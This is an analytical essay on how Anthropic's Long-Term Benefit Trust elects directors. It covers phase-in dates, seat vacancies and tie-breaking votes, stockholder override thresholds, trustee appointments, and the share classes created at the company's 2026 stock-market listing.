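Anthropic created Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round, announced in May 2023. A certificate can reserve board seats for one class of stock, so that only holders of that class vote on who fills them. Anthropic reserved some seats this way for the Trust and one for investors from the Series C onward. The Trust originally held 1,000 Class T shares, which a reverse split in September 2026 combined into one, according to loops. The number of shares doesn't affect the Trust's power, because nobody else votes on its seats.

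The Trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said it didn't hand over a majority at once because the structure was an experiment and a gradual start left time to correct mistakes. It also thought that a young business often runs best with simple governance and few people to consult, and that checks matter more once its effects on society grow.

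For the final step, the certificate defines a "Final Phase-In Date" as the earlier of:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027
- eight months after the date on which the board determines that the company has reached $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised"

The fixed date matches Anthropic's promise that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years whatever happened. Fundraising could bring that majority forward but not delay it, so the Trust's eventual majority did not depend on the company's success or the board's cooperation.

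### Working out the dates

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, written in June 2024, reports that the Trust would be able to elect two of the five directors in July 2024 and three in November 2024. November 2024 is two and a half years before the fixed date, so the funding milestone must have determined the timing. The board would have made its finding eight months earlier, in about March 2024.

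The fundraising record is consistent with this. The *Anthropic Report* (2024) from Notice.co, a firm that sells data on private companies, lists about $125 million for Anthropic's Series A, $982 million for Series B and $446 million for Series C, or $1.55 billion in all. Series D added $5.54 billion, bringing the total to $7.1 billion. According to Notice.co, Anthropic announced that round on 28 March 2024, eight months before 28 November.

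Notice.co also gives 28 January 2024 as the date the round closed. If the board had made its finding that day, the Trust would have gained its majority in September, so the board seems to have waited about two months. The delay may mean little, since the money from a large round often arrives in instalments.

The board that made this finding had no directors from the Trust, which did not elect its first until May. The finding therefore started the period after which the existing directors would lose their majority, and they apparently made it without much delay. They may have acted in good faith, but they also had little room to do otherwise, because a funding total is easy to verify. Investors know what they paid, accountants record it, and large rounds make the news. If the directors had denied in April 2024 that the company had raised $6 billion, its own records would probably have shown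 a total about $1 billion higher.

Any dispute over whether loans count toward the threshold would have been short, because in September 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a single funding round of $13 billion, more than twice the required amount.

The directors had more discretion over timing. The eight months run from the board's determination, not from the day the money arrives, so the board could have delayed the Trust's majority by leaving the item off its agenda. A finding in September 2025 would have delayed the majority until May 2026. With no finding, the Trust would have waited until May 2027, 30 months longer than it did. Delay would also have postponed the higher stockholder vote thresholds for changing the Trust, which the certificate ties to the same date. A drafter could remove most of this discretion by starting the eight months when the money reaches the company's account and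 having the auditor confirm the date.

### The right and its use

According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust was to elect its first director in September 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at about the same time, leaving four directors. The Trust gained the right to a second seat that July and a third in November, but the board stayed at four until Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025.

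Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board on 13 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its announcement only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust had chosen him. A later announcement supports this. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined as the seventh director in April, Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." A majority of seven is four, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan make only three. Common shareholders elect Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elect Yasmin Razavi, which leaves Liddell as the fourth Trust appointee.

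| Date | Event | Trust's directors, out of those serving | What the Trust could elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| July 2024 | Right to a second seat begins | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| November 2024 | Right to a third seat begins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 of 6 | A majority |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
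| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 | 4 of 7 |

The Trust filled its second seat about ten months after it could have, and its third about 15 months after it could have. Kreps's old seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, when loops published a list of the directors. In the 23 months before that date, the Trust's directors outnumbered the other directors for at most two months.

The board's makeup may explain part of the delay. Under the 2024 certificate, once the Trust had three of the five seats, preferred investors would elect one director and common shareholders the other. By May 2025 all five seats were filled, three of them by people the Trust had not chosen (the two Amodeis and Razavi). If the 2024 allocation still applied, the Trust could have taken its third seat only by displacing one of those three, most likely one of the Amodeis, since common shareholders were entitled to just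 one director.

Anthropic avoided this by enlarging the board to seven. Common shareholders now elect two directors, preferred investors one and the Trust four. Both founders stayed, and the Trust still got its majority, with 57 percent of the seats instead of 60. The certificate needs to specify which seat changes hands at each step and when its occupant must leave. Otherwise the trustees have to start by removing a director, possibly the founder who helped choose them.

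### What a vacancy does when the chief executive breaks ties

Each director normally has one vote. If the vote is tied, Anthropic's certificate gives the chief executive an additional, deciding vote, provided he is also a director and has no conflict of interest. Seven directors voting for or against can't tie, but six can split three to three, and the chief executive's additional vote can then decide the outcome.

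Suppose the board votes on whether to delay a new model for more safety testing. The Trust's directors all want the delay and everyone else opposes it. A full board approves the delay by four votes to three. If Kreps's seat is empty, the vote is tied three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, can cast his additional vote and defeat the proposal. If one of the other directors' seats were empty instead, the Trust's directors would still win by four to two.

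A vote to dismiss the chief executive works differently because he would have a conflict of interest and so lose his additional vote. If he recused himself, the Trust's three directors could remove him by three votes to two. If he cast his ordinary vote against the motion, nobody could break the resulting tie, and he would keep his job.

In practice the Trust's directors may seldom vote as a group. The trustees can also fill a vacancy at any time, so they could do it before an important meeting if they had a candidate ready and knew the decision was coming. A vacancy is most dangerous when a decision comes up suddenly, which seems fairly likely at a company that expects its technology to cause emergencies.

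In its registration statement, Anthropic writes that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. "Authorized members" refers to board seats, so the statement would be accurate even if one of the Trust's seats were empty. Who would win a vote depends on the directors in office.

The Trust has a majority of only one seat, so it loses that majority whenever one of its seats falls vacant. If the Trust had five of seven seats, it would still have a four-to-two majority after losing a director, but investors might refuse to give it that many. A smaller change would be to suspend the chief executive's additional vote while one of the Trust's seats is empty, or to let the Trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote. Neither would be very new, since the certificate already lets one director vote twice in some circumstances.

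loops notes that under earlier versions of the certificate, certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement needed approval from either the director elected by preferred investors or 61 percent of all directors. A majority of three Trust directors on a board of five is only 60 percent, so they would have needed a fourth vote on those matters. On a board of seven, a majority of four would have needed a fifth. The September 2026 version no longer contains this rule, although investors may have kept similar powers in the agreement.

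### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to the way nonprofit hospitals replace their directors. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views, but Morley and colleagues mention no company veto. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether they should stay.

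| Trustee | Main background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Development charity | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | |
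| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, central banking | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | |

The trustees have been as slow to fill their own seats as they have been to fill the board's. They appointed Fontaine 18 months after Matheny left, and from April 2024 until that appointment, only three of the five trustee seats were filled. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board during this period, in November 2024. If the trustees decide by majority vote, two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's directors.

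The pace of appointments has since picked up. Anthropic announced the appointment of Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January (Anthropic, 2026) and of Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chair, in July (Anthropic, 2026). But one seat was still vacant when Stubbs joined, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). It had opened in August, when Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

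Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the Trust's independence. Trustees can't own shares in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious financial reason to side with management. But a trustee who might later want a well-paid job there still has a reason not to annoy the people who would offer it. This is true even if nobody discussed a job until late in the trustee's service, as may well be the case here. A trust agreement could bar trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave, though this would put off some good candidates.

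### Explanations for the slow appointments, and criticism

There is a reasonable case for patience. The phase-in sets no deadline for the Trust to use its right, and a bad director can do more harm than a vacant seat. Suitable people are often busy, and some have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out restrictions from a government job. The trustees may also have been content with the existing directors. Everyone on the board knew the trustees could fill the third seat at any time after November 2024, so the right may have influenced decisions without being used.

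These explanations are more plausible for a delay of three or four months than for one of 15. Outsiders also can't check the last one, because until there is a dispute, a right that works as a threat looks the same as one that has no effect. A shortage of people was probably part of the problem. Three trustees with other jobs had to find directors and new trustees at the same time, and they had no obligation to report their progress in either search.

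*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raised the questions of why the first appointment had come late and how the Trust had selected Kreps as early as June 2024. In October 2026, loops was still urging the trustees to fill the empty board seat. Such delays matter because, under the tie-breaking rule, management gains votes for as long as the trustees fail to act.

Other critics care more about whom the Trust has chosen as directors, all four of whom made their names running or financing large businesses. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the list of trustees supports his view. According to the registration statement, the trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research group, clearly had that expertise, but he left in April 2024, and none of the four trustees serving in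 late October 2026 had made a career in AI safety.

Anthropic could answer that a board needs only to ask for the safety evidence, understand it and be willing to delay a profitable product, not do the research itself. Narasimhan has relevant experience, having overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where companies routinely wait years for safety data. But directors without technical training depend heavily on what the company's staff tell them. The Trust would be a more convincing check if at least one trustee or director could question those staff on equal terms, or if a few researchers worked for the trustees rather than for Anthropic.

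### Does money raised track the stakes?

The drafters set the threshold at $6 billion in 2023, about four times what Anthropic had raised by then. Anthropic reached it in ten months, though the drafters may have expected that to take years.

By late October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or more than 23 times the threshold. Its valuation rose from $18.1 billion at the Series D to $965 billion in May 2026. In hindsight, the milestone came very early in Anthropic's growth. For a provision meant to protect the public, too early is better than too late, because trustees can wait to use their power but may miss the important decisions if they get it late.

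A funding total is still a crude measure, because it mainly reflects how much investors expect a company to earn. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, so most of the money had not yet paid for computing power or researchers.

The threshold also took effect only once, and after November 2024 the Trust's formal rights stayed much the same while the company's value rose about fiftyfold. Further thresholds could have added to the Trust's capacity as well as its votes. At $20 billion, for example, the company could have been required to pay for independent staff, and at $50 billion the trustees could have been required to fill any vacancy within 90 days.

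Those later thresholds would need a measure other than money raised, because a company with enough revenue can pay for its own growth. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it could become far more powerful without selling another share. Annual revenue or computing spending would be harder to keep below a threshold at that stage, and an auditor could check either one almost as easily as the money raised in a funding round.

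## Protecting the right from amendment and outvoting

The Trust's right to elect directors depends on the documents that grant it, and Anthropic deliberately included a way to change it. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

Morley and colleagues explain that the same amendment rules apply to the certificate, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Under the override, a supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees. The trustees can't vote against it because Class T stock has no vote on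 matters that go to stockholders generally. They have to rely on other stockholders to object, or on the directors they have elected.

### The override thresholds

Stockholders could reach the required majority by winning a vote in each of three groups of shares or by winning a larger percentage of all votes counted together. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the figures, which rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

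| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Class by class (all three needed)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75 percent |
| Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least half |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75 percent |
| **Or all voting shares together** | At least 75 percent | At least 85 percent |

The Series A threshold fell slightly, since exactly half became enough. This may be a drafting error. The Series A investors presumably got a separate vote because the Trust's predecessor was part of the deal they signed in 2021.

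Anthropic set the thresholds to rise because by then it would have more experience with the Trust and the stakes would be higher. The one-year lag could serve as a trial period, letting stockholders observe a board with a Trust majority before the arrangement becomes harder to undo. However, the year had already ended when the Trust elected its majority in April 2026. A drafter who wants a real trial should start the year when the directors who form that majority take their seats.

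### How many votes can stop an override

To stop an override, a group of stockholders has to block both routes. Before November 2025 it needed more than 25 percent of all votes, plus at least half the votes in one of the three classes. After that it needed more than 15 percent of all votes, plus more than a quarter of the founders' stock or of the other voting preferred stock. (More than half of the Series A would also do.)

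Suppose the founders have 40 of 100 votes, the Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 30, and employees and other common stockholders 20. Under the earlier rules, the class-by-class route took just over 40 votes, made up of a little more than 20 from the founders, 5 from the Series A investors and 15 from the other preferred investors. Under the later rules, it took 57.5. Both totals are far below the 75 or 85 votes needed on the overall route.

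| Who objects | Votes needed to stop an override before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 26 of their 40 | 16 of their 40 |
| Other preferred investors | 26 of their 30 | 16 of their 30 |
| Series A investors | Cannot stop it alone | Cannot stop it alone |
| Employees and other common stockholders | Cannot stop it alone | Cannot stop it alone |

The employees could block the 85 percent route with their 20 votes, but their votes don't count in the class-by-class route. Founders and investors who agreed with each other could use that route to override the Trust even if every employee objected.

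The founders are in the strongest position. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares. If their voting stock was also equally divided in 2025, five of them could have stopped an override in this example under the earlier rules, and three could have under the later ones. The thresholds therefore protect the Trust well against investors while the founders support it, but much less against founders and investors acting together.

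The division of votes was never made public, but some large investors' shares would not count towards an override. The comments under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) quote an interview in which Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares. Shares held by the Series B investors, who had bought or inherited much of their stock from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would not count either. This excluded the investors that outsiders worried about most, but it also gave everyone else's votes more weight.

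The division of votes could also change. According to loops, a simple majority of the board can issue more of the stock that the certificate already authorizes. If opponents of an override hold 30 of the 100 votes in a class, they can block a 75 percent vote. If the company then sells supporters of the override new shares with another 100 votes, the opponents have only 15 percent and can no longer block it. Directors elected by the Trust can prevent such a sale only once they control the board.

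### The separate vote of the board

Changing the part of the certificate that creates Class T stock also requires the votes of at least 75 percent of the board. That is four directors on a board of five, or six on a board of seven, so two directors can block an amendment on either board by voting no. The chief executive's additional vote makes no difference, because it only breaks ties.

The trustees can also remove the directors they elected, so they could dismiss one who favoured the amendment before it came to a vote. Once the Trust has filled two seats, its trustees have close to a veto over changes to this part of the certificate.

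They did not have it for most of the Trust's early life. From May 2024 to May 2025, the Trust had one director, Jay Kreps, on a board of four, and the other three directors made up exactly 75 percent. If the rule counts directors in office, those three could have approved an amendment over his objection, in a year when the stockholder thresholds were also at their lowest. If it counts all five seats, they would have been one vote short. There is no sign that anyone tried. The trustees could have removed that possibility in July 2024 by filling their second seat.

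### Readings of the certificate that conflict

People who have read the certificates disagree about whether they contain an override. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, written from the 2024 text, mainly treats the thresholds and the board vote as the way to strip the Trust of its rights. But according to a footnote, one article seems to make the Class T stock permanent unless the Trust chooses to convert it, and to forbid Anthropic from disempowering its holder while the stock exists. Stein-Perlman, who also wrote that post, thought this reading "seems crazy" and suspected a misunderstanding.

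Two years later, loops reached much the same conclusion about the September 2026 certificate. On that reading, no provision lets other stockholders override the Trust, because converting its stock requires the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Delaware's rule that a class votes separately on amendments that would harm it also supports this reading. The text may have changed between 2024 and 2026, but both readers noticed that the Trust's consent was required.

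The two readings may be compatible. The thresholds in the certificate could be an extra requirement for changes the trustees support, and the failsafe could be in the trust agreement, where loops assumed it must be. The trust agreement could, for example, require the trustees to consent once enough stockholders had voted for a change.

The location matters because it affects whether an override needs a board vote. If it does, two Trust directors can block it, so the failsafe hardly works without the trustees' cooperation. If stockholders can use the trust agreement instead, 57.5 votes in the example above might end the Trust's power even if its directors object.

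Readers also disagree about which directors the Trust controlled. Stein-Perlman believes that Daniela Amodei's seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees left her in it, while loops places her in a seat elected by common stockholders on the later, seven-member board. If Stein-Perlman is right about 2024, the trustees could have gained a second reliable vote against an amendment at any time by replacing her, but they could not rely on her vote while she stayed.

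### The 61 percent clause

Sometime between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a rule to its certificate that certain matters might need the approval of either the investors' director or 61 percent of the directors in office. A separate Investors' Rights Agreement listed those matters.

The Trust's majority fell short of 61 percent whether it had three of five seats or four of seven. On a full board of seven, the Trust's four directors needed one more vote, which could have come from Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director, or from either of the Amodeis. Razavi therefore had no veto of her own, but she and both founders could together block the Trust's majority on those matters.

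The 61 percent threshold looks chosen so that three votes out of five would fall short. There may be an innocent reason for this, since investors commonly ask for a say over matters such as selling the company, and the drafters may have wanted such decisions to have support from beyond the Trust. How much power the Trust lost depends on which decisions the clause listed, and outsiders couldn't see that list. The Trust lost little if the list covered only new borrowing, but if it covered dismissing the chief executive, the Trust lost the main way a board can make management obey it.

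The clause limited the actions the Trust's directors could take, but they could still have voted down a proposal that needed the board's approval, such as a sale of the company. It is less clear whether releasing a dangerous model needs that approval. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board. If management can release a model without the board's approval, the directors have to step in themselves, and the number of votes they need to act becomes crucial.

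The September 2026 certificate no longer contains the clause, but according to loops, it still gives the investors' director one power: issuing some kinds of stock without that director's approval triggers anti-dilution protections. Any further powers would be in the Investors' Rights Agreement, and Rijo lists an agreement of that kind among the exhibits to the October 2026 filing.

The clause also shows how a company can weaken a right without amending it. The special thresholds protect the part of the certificate that creates Class T stock, but Anthropic put the clause in the rules on how the board votes. It is unclear whether the trustees agreed. A drafter can close this gap by requiring the trust's consent to any change, anywhere in the documents, that would stop a majority of directors from acting.

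### Advance notice of major actions

A trust that holds every board seat it is owed can still lose control if the company sells itself or moves its technology elsewhere. The Class T stock therefore entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. From July 2024, the certificate required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying 50 percent or more of the total votes. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Without that rule, the company could transfer its best model to another business, and the trustees would be choosing directors for a company that no longer had it.

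A right to be notified of a decision does not include the power to block it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. According to the other accounts, it can do so only through its directors. If they hold four of seven board seats, they can vote down a transfer. If they hold three of six, the chief executive can break a tie in favour of the transfer, provided he has no conflict of interest.

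Five days is very little time to change that. If notice arrives on a Thursday evening, the trustees have perhaps three working days to understand the transaction, instruct lawyers and fill any empty seat. They have previously taken months to appoint a director, so they would need a candidate who had already agreed to serve at short notice.

The 50 percent threshold is also high. Unless the certificate adds related sales together, two sales of 30 percent could transfer a majority of the votes without any notice. Stein-Perlman would have preferred 2 percent, but admitted not knowing how much that would burden the company. It could be a nuisance, since an ordinary funding round might cross it. A 10 percent threshold that counts all sales to the same group within a year would catch a gradual takeover with far fewer false alarms.

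Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for some reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. This right helps only if the trustees know what to ask for, so it works best alongside notice.

### The unpublished trust agreement

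The answer to nearly every question about the override depended on the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private for more than three years. On 22 October 2026, days before Anthropic filed the agreement with its registration statement, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. During those years, outsiders could read the thresholds in the certificate but couldn't check whether the trust agreement offered an easier way around them.

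loops infers from the certificate that the Trust was a party to a second private document, a Voting Agreement, which might have bound it to choose directors in certain ways. If the Trust had promised to elect whomever the company nominated, for example, it would still have the formal right to elect directors but no choice over whom to elect. The agreement also defined who counted as a "Founder", which determined whose stock counted in one of the three override votes.

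Morley and colleagues had disclosed a term of the trust agreement that worried critics. Under it, the company could enforce the Trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. The Trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored its purpose, but Delaware law allows the agreement to name others who can.

Stein-Perlman at first thought this could let Anthropic or its stockholders easily subvert the Trust. He later reported being told that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this. That is the more natural reading, since enforcing a trust means making the trustees follow its terms and doesn't include changing them.

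It could still put pressure on the trustees. Their purpose includes balancing stockholders' financial interests against everyone else's. If they elected directors who halted sales of a profitable model for a year, long-standing stockholders could sue, arguing that the trustees had ignored stockholders' financial interests. The trustees might well win, but people who serve without a stake in the company may not want to spend a year in court. The company is less likely to sue once the Trust's appointees control its board.

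### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the Trust in May 2024. Anthropic had admitted that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but had not published the size of the majority required. A few investors might easily be able to form that majority. They might never need to use it, because trustees have a reason not to provoke investors who can take away their power. Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing a few percentages, and because it hadn't, Stein-Perlman suspected that the details would look bad.

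He objected to the secrecy and suggested letting an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion. He did not argue for giving the Trust as much power as possible. At the end of the post, which also appeared on AI Lab Watch, his site on AI companies' safety practices, he conceded that others should perhaps be able to intervene if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

The next month he obtained the certificate from Delaware and found the thresholds and the board vote in it. He called finding nothing bad "a small positive update", but wrote that all his concerns still stood in some form. After learning more about who held the shares, he tentatively judged the thresholds very reasonable, though Amazon's and Google's investments still confused him. He kept asking for the trust agreement.

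The suspicion about Anthropic's silence has held up least well. The percentages were respectable, and anyone could have paid the state for a copy and seen them, so the company was not hiding an embarrassing number. His point about the threat of an override holds up better. In the example above, a coalition with 57.5 of the 100 votes could meet the stockholder threshold, and trustees would have to consider whether one might form.

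Other readers doubted that the documents mattered much. One argued that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions if the Trust could stop the company for months or years, so the two investors must have some power that the certificate doesn't show. Others replied that investors might think a long pause unlikely, or accept a chance of losing everything in return for a large expected gain. These replies are persuasive, since venture investors routinely take such risks. An investment shows how the investor expects the trustees to act, but it doesn't establish the limits of their power.

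More troubling, the board itself may have little power over management and staff. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman in 2023, but employees and investors got the decision reversed within days. No amendment threshold would have helped the directors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the AI Lab Watch post argued that few boards are very effective, so outsiders should expect structures like the Trust to work poorly until they see good evidence otherwise. That evidence doesn't exist yet, because the Trust has never had a public fight with management or stockholders.

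### Why let anyone override the trustees

Trustees can act badly too. They choose their own successors, and Class T stock has no expiration date, as Lichtenberg notes. If three of five trustees filled the board with friends or pursued a private cause, they could re-elect each other every year. Frazier calls choosing five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

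A court can deal more easily with trustees who break the trust's rules than with trustees who follow them but have poor judgment. Such trustees might refuse to release any new model while less careful competitors took the company's customers. The Trust might also stop functioning. While it was down to three trustees, two more resignations might have left one person choosing directors for one of the world's most valuable AI companies. Anthropic also argued that few people get a structure like this right on the first attempt. Without a failsafe, an early drafting mistake could remain in place for as long as the company exists.

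A supermajority requirement applies equally whether stockholders want to override the Trust because its trustees are bad or because its decisions are expensive. Stockholders are most likely to unite against the Trust when it is costing them a lot of money, which could be when it is doing its job. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 percent makes both kinds of override harder. The protection also depends on whose votes count, which will change with the offering. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust after that.

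A drafter can better separate the two problems by limiting what an override does. Stockholders could be allowed to remove the trustees but not to abolish the right to elect directors, and an outside body such as a university or a court would choose the replacements. That would get rid of corrupt or absent trustees, but it would be much less useful to stockholders who only wanted to stop a costly safety decision, because the new trustees might make the same one. The override could also take effect six months after the vote, so that nobody could use it to push through a decision already before the board. However, bad trustees would then keep their power for those six months unless a court suspended them sooner.

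## Reallocating control at a stock-market listing: Anthropic's 2026 share classes

A stock-market listing is a common trigger for changes in control. In most of the venture contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg read, the investors' special shares became ordinary ones when the company went public, and their extra powers lapsed. Anthropic's early investors similarly lost the right to elect a director of their own in November 2026. The listing also moved power towards insiders. The seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on most questions that go to stockholders, and employees gained a vote on a few. The Trust kept its right to elect most of the board.

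### The offering and the five share classes

Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, the day the Securities and Exchange Commission declared its registration statement effective. The company sold about 956 million Class A shares, and existing stockholders sold another 24 million. The price was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the total raised at a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic expected to close the sale on 20 November and to issue the founders' special share immediately before closing.

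At that price and valuation, Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered a little over 5 percent of the company. The registration statement of 26 October divides the stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
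| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

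A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept this division and changed only the timing of Class E, which the company would now authorise immediately before the offering closed.

The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote is fixed, so if Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the other Class A holders' share of the vote shrinks. The same happens when a partner such as Amazon sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, because those shares generally become Class A and gain votes.

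The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their share of the votes. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 9 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the group with less than 2 percent of the company but the same majority of the general vote.

Together, the Trust and the founders elect every director. Their powers should not be added as if they were percentages of one vote, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Trust has no vote on general matters, and the founders have no vote on the Trust's seats.

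### Who decides: a director, a proposal and a change to the Trust

The Trust's trustees alone fill four of the board's seven seats, and a general vote fills the other three. Founder LLC holds 50.1 percent of the votes in that general vote, and a majority of the seven founders directs all of them. Four founders can therefore elect a candidate even if the other three and every public stockholder object.

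Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one of those three directors. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which carries a Reuters story on a draft of the filing, reports that the Class F and Class A holders would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director not yet named. The founders would therefore choose all three minority directors, a choice they used to share with investors. If one of the Trust's seats is empty, the founders' three directors would now equal the Trust's three.

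Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests. If five founders oppose it and two support it, Founder LLC votes against the proposal and it fails, even if every Class A share is in favour. Anthropic warned buyers in the registration statement that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Public stockholders affect the outcome only when no majority of the founders backs either side. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the remaining six split three to three, and 60 percent of the Class A votes favour the pension fund's proposal. Then 60 percent of the Class F votes also go to the proposal, and it passes. Seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so the rule will matter mostly when someone abstains or when the group has shrunk to an even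 number.

In a deadlock, each Class A vote counts about double, because it also helps determine how part of the founders' share is voted. This adds some weight to two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found in the exhibits, which let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. Those votes make no difference while the founders agree, but they could help him win when his co-founders are evenly divided.

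Most stockholder proposals only advise the board, and the Trust elects most of the directors, so the board could publish the tests even after the founders had voted down a proposal to do so. Delaware generally requires both the directors and a majority of the voting stock to approve a merger, so the founders and the Trust's directors could each block a sale that the other group wanted.

The third decision, a change to the Trust's powers, is the hardest to work out. If the trustees agree, the main question is which other approvals the company needs. If they object, the change's supporters have to use an override.

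### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees can overrule the Trust, but his list of takeaways gives no percentages. In loops's reading, the certificate in force shortly before the listing did not let stockholders override the Trust without its consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement. Suppose that agreement requires 85 percent of all votes, a figure from the 2024 text quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and that 12 billion of the company's 18 billion shares are Class A. The founders have 50.1 percent of the votes through their special share and another 7 percent through their own Class A stock. Employees would need about 56 percent of all Class A shares to supply the remaining 28 points. They probably own far less, so founders and employees cannot overrule the Trust with their ordinary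 votes unless the real threshold is much lower.

Mowshowitz's claim makes more sense if employees vote their Class E stock. Popular AI says that class exists to vote on "specified protections", and the Trust's rights are an obvious candidate. On this reading, an override needs approval from the founders through Class F and from employees through Class E. This would also explain why Anthropic gave employees a separate class with no claim on profits, when many of them presumably own ordinary shares already. The claim is probably right, but anyone copying the rule should take the exact thresholds from the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 99.1, and from the new certificate.

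How easily the trustees could be overruled depends on the voting thresholds and on whether the directors must also approve. If Class E had 5,000 holders with one vote each and a simple majority were enough, 2,501 employees and four founders could overrule all the trustees. If the threshold were 85 percent, 751 employees could block the change. Under the 2024 certificate, an amendment to the Trust's stock needed approval from 75 percent of the board. If that rule survived, two of the Trust's directors could still block an amendment.

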